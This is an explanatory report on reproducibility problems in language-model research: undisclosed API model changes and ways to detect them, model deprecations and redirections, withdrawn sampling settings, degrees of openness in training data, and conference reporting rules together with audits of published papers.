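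The log-probability test is also limited because only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the output text. The researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different first tokens, a sign that the most likely tokens are nearly tied. Even a slight change in the weights tends to break the tie, after which the prompt always produces the same token. Hourly monitoring with five such prompts would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. That is more than the log-probability test costs, but the next-best method that uses only output text costs $67 for similar accuracy.

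In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight changed and stayed changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights, even though the requested name included a version number.

Providers have disclosed other changes after the fact. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues recount that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs may have affected the results of any experiment run on the models in that period. Three times in 2025, a changed system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, reached the public. A system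 prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### Withdrawal

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. Some may only have mentioned the model, but the count also missed papers published elsewhere or still in preparation. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but this was little help to anyone checking those papers, because a different result could mean either that the original study was wrong or that the two models differ.

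The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports that after protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that researchers would keep their access to Codex. A company spokesperson defended the short notice by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited beta. Researchers had to apply, however, and OpenAI decided whom to admit and granted access only for a limited time. Snapshots of its newer models were little more dependable, since at that time the company kept them for only three months.

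Notice periods are now longer. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 received the full six months and shuts down on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after its snapshot date. But OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would retire its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

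Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and often not much more. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 60 days later. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models available again one day. OpenAI's deprecation page contains no such promise. Outside researchers could use the preserved weights to re-run experiments, but only if Anthropic grants access. So far, it has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but did not shut down entirely. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has made no similar commitment for future models.

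When a model disappears from Anthropic's API, requests for it fail with an error message. Google often sends them to a newer model instead. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash was now answering all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had become generally available only eight weeks earlier. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, lists further cases. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from December 15, requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon. Redirecting requests keeps customers' software running, but it is riskier for research than an error message, because a researcher who re-runs an old script may get a full set of results without realising that they come from a different model.

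Providers are also withdrawing the settings that researchers use to limit randomness. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from its October 21 API version. In earlier versions, recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default. Researchers who tried to repeat the ChatGPT study on these models at its original temperature of 0.1 would get an error.

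## Undisclosed training data, open weights and reporting rules

The 2023 survey recommended using only open models, to avoid the problem of models changing or disappearing. Most models called open are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, but the developer usually keeps the training data private. Without that data, researchers can repeat experiments on a model but cannot rebuild it or check how it came to behave as it does.

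### What it takes to rebuild a model

Anyone who wants to rebuild a model needs more than its code and data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* lists what jointly determines the result:

- the training code
- the training data, often billions of documents
- the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the seed
- the random numbers actually drawn during training, which depend on how the machines schedule their work as well as on the seed
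- the software, from the training framework down to the compiler
- the hardware, including the GPU model, its driver and the connections between machines

The paper also includes the weights, which anyone rebuilding the model needs for comparison. If the developer publishes only some of these items, outsiders cannot even confirm that the released weights came from the training procedure the developer describes.

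A list of sources does not fully describe the training data. Developers filter the raw text, for instance by removing duplicates and low-quality pages, and then order what remains. Two teams that start from the same copy of the web but set their filters differently will train on different text.

The survey mentions datasets that consist only of web addresses. Later teams may be unable to rebuild these datasets exactly, even when the developer hides nothing. If a list has a billion addresses and 2 percent of the pages have changed or vanished, a later team's dataset will differ from the original in 20 million documents. The curator could publish a hash of every page so that later users can tell which ones have changed, but they could not recover the old text from the hashes.

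### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The questions include whether a company describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and whether it releases code that lets others train and run the model. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

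Some of this drop occurred because the researchers changed the index's questions and made several of them stricter. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their practices, down from 74 percent the year before.

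Companies that release model weights vary widely in how much else they disclose. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are among the most influential, averaged 30.

The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These laws are meant to help copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers hold companies to account. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws do not reveal the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems. A summary also lacks the detail needed to rebuild the training dataset. For example, it might state that a tenth of the text was computer code without identifying which files the developer used.

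### Degrees of openness

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* explains that the definition does not require the data itself because developers often have no right to pass it on. The data may contain personal information or copyrighted works, or the developer may have collected it under legal exceptions that allow text mining but not redistribution.

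The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, objects that an equivalent dataset is not the original, so the definition does not require the scientific process to be reproducible. A model built from similar data can at best agree statistically with the original. If it does not, the cause may be a mistake in the original work or the difference in data. Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes the Linux operating system, also object that most models meeting the definition would fail Debian's own rules, because nobody is allowed to redistribute their training data.

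Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met even this compromise, because none included the data recipe the definition asks for.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes: Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Open Science, the most complete, requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and log files. Even with all 17 of the framework's components, retraining is not guaranteed to produce identical weights, because hardware and software can change the order of floating-point additions.

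A few projects do publish their data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) names three model families as the most open: Pythia, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face. All three come with weights, data, training code and checkpoints. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

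The PolyPythias researchers used Pythia's release to retrain its smaller models and got similar scores, which shows that such a release can make training reproducible. The retraining was not fully independent, because three of the seven researchers had also helped create Pythia.

### Is using only open models an easy fix?

The survey's remedy depends on an open model staying the same. A downloaded copy does not change, but the developer can update or remove the public version. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if possible, to keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows.

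They also write that companies that run open-weight models for customers solve the problem of changing versions. The audits by Chauvin and colleagues contradict this, because most of the suspected changes they found were at such companies. To be sure of the weights, researchers have to run the model on a machine they control, which can be rented.

Even then, identical answers require a fixed software and hardware setup and either a constant batch size or batch-invariant kernels. Researchers who run the model themselves can control these conditions, but API users depend on the provider.

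Whether weights are enough also depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with closed models, by which they mean systems that take in text and return text through a hidden process:

- **Versioning:** the system behind a name may change or disappear, so past outputs may say little about future ones.
- **Credit assignment:** the user sees the output of a whole product, which may include a hidden system prompt, web search, filters and several models. If the product does well at arithmetic, the reason may be a built-in calculator.
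- **Information restriction:** the user gets text but not the full set of probabilities or the model's internal states.

A researcher testing whether a model's predictions fit the physical world needs to compare the probabilities it gives to different words. In one of the paper's examples, a camper who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater to use instead. Filling it with leaves would be unusual but would work, and filling it with water would not. The researcher needs to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is some other word. Asking a closed model which ending makes more sense is a different test, because it also measures how well the model answers questions. Larger and more heavily fine-tuned models are better at that, so the result may make their predictions look better than they are.

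Michaelov and colleagues use these problems to sort research goals:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
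| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

Readers can check a verifiable solution, such as a mathematical proof, for themselves, so it does not matter whether the model would produce it again. For the goals in the middle of the table, a provider could help by letting users choose an exact version, promising lasting access to it and giving assurances that users can rely on both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all three.

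The answers for open-weight models are somewhat generous. As the paper notes, a model may have seen the test questions during training, which can greatly affect its score. Anyone with the weights can repeat the measurement, but without the training data it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

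The remedy also works only if an open model can replace a closed one. The performance gap is now small. Mozilla reports that on September 1, 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed one on a widely used index of test results. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

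Cost can be a bigger obstacle, because running a large model requires expensive GPUs and some expertise. Publicly funded services in the United States and Europe help by giving researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

An open model cannot replace a closed one when the closed product is the subject of the research. Hundreds of millions of people use systems such as ChatGPT, and a study of how those systems affect their users, or of the harm they cause, has to examine the systems themselves. In such cases, Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model the right choice, provided the researchers explain why they need it and do not generalise too far.

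### What journals and conferences ask for

Several large conferences require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the rules of 28 publication venues. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced its checklist in 2019 and extended it to ethics and social impact in 2021. ICML and AAAI, two other major AI conferences, soon adopted similar ones. Such checklists cover the availability of code and data, the computing used and how authors report results.

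Rules about closed models are much rarer. Michaelov and colleagues know of only one, from ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language processing. It tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. They propose a checklist of their own with three questions:

1. Do the paper's main claims assume that a model's behaviour will hold beyond the runs reported?
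2. If so, have the authors clearly identified the system, and is it stable and available for others to check?
3. Is there enough information about the model to support the claim?

Researchers who use an API-only model would usually have to answer "no" to the second question and give a strong justification. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat a missing justification as grounds for rejection.

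For studies that use closed models, Siddiq and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model name, API version, access date and all settings, and archiving the prompts with sample requests and responses. They also suggest including at least one open model, so that others can repeat part of the study if the closed model becomes unavailable. These records cannot restore a lost model, and readers can use the date mainly to judge when they should no longer expect the same behaviour. To account for random variation, researchers also need the repeated runs and error bars that Yuan and colleagues advise.

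### What papers actually report

Closed models dominate some fields. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models published between 2020 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of these, 130 (85 percent) used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models. Prompts were involved in 146 of the papers, 59 of which did not publish them.

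The need to study real products explains only some of the use of closed models. In 36 papers, the researchers examined how people see language models or tools built on them, which can require the actual product. But in 96, the model was a component of a system the researchers had built, and an open model might have worked. Few authors explained their choice of model. Many described their systems as modular, meaning someone could swap in another model later. Pang and colleagues argue that models behave differently, so authors who say this should discuss how a swap would affect their results.

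Siddiq and colleagues checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software engineering. They looked for seven kinds of problems that make a study harder to reproduce:

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Access: unclear or restrictive licences, proprietary services | 35.9% |
| Code: missing, incomplete or unusable | 35.5% |
| Versions: no exact version of a model, dataset or program | 32.2% |
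| Environment: missing details of software or hardware | 21.1% |
| Model: missing weights, prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Data: unavailable or poorly described | 8.0% |
| Documentation: missing or vague instructions | 3.6% |
| None of these | 13.3% |

The figure of 13.3 percent, or 85 papers, is probably too favourable. Siddiq and colleagues also report that 572 papers do not mention the hardware and only 68 do, so at least 17 of the 85 supposedly problem-free papers must omit it. Similarly, 199 papers do not give their exact prompts, although only 59 count as having a model problem. The researchers inspected the shared material but did not repeat the experiments, so an attempt to reproduce a paper without visible problems might still fail.

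The share of papers with missing version details rose from 12.5 percent in 2022 to 40.8 percent in 2025. The share with code problems fell from 44.1 percent in 2023 to 31.4 percent in 2025, but this may reflect which papers were sampled, because the later papers come mostly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider mix. Those conferences have some of the strictest rules, which makes the rise in missing version details more striking.

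Those conferences also award badges to papers when reviewers find their code and data to be available, working or reusable. In the audit's figures for 2025, 21 percent of the 34 papers with badges had code problems, compared with 34 percent of the 135 without. But missing versions affected 50 percent of the papers with badges and 39 percent of the others. Although the group with badges is small, and missing versions were counted for software libraries as well as models, the figures give no sign that badges lead authors to record versions more carefully.
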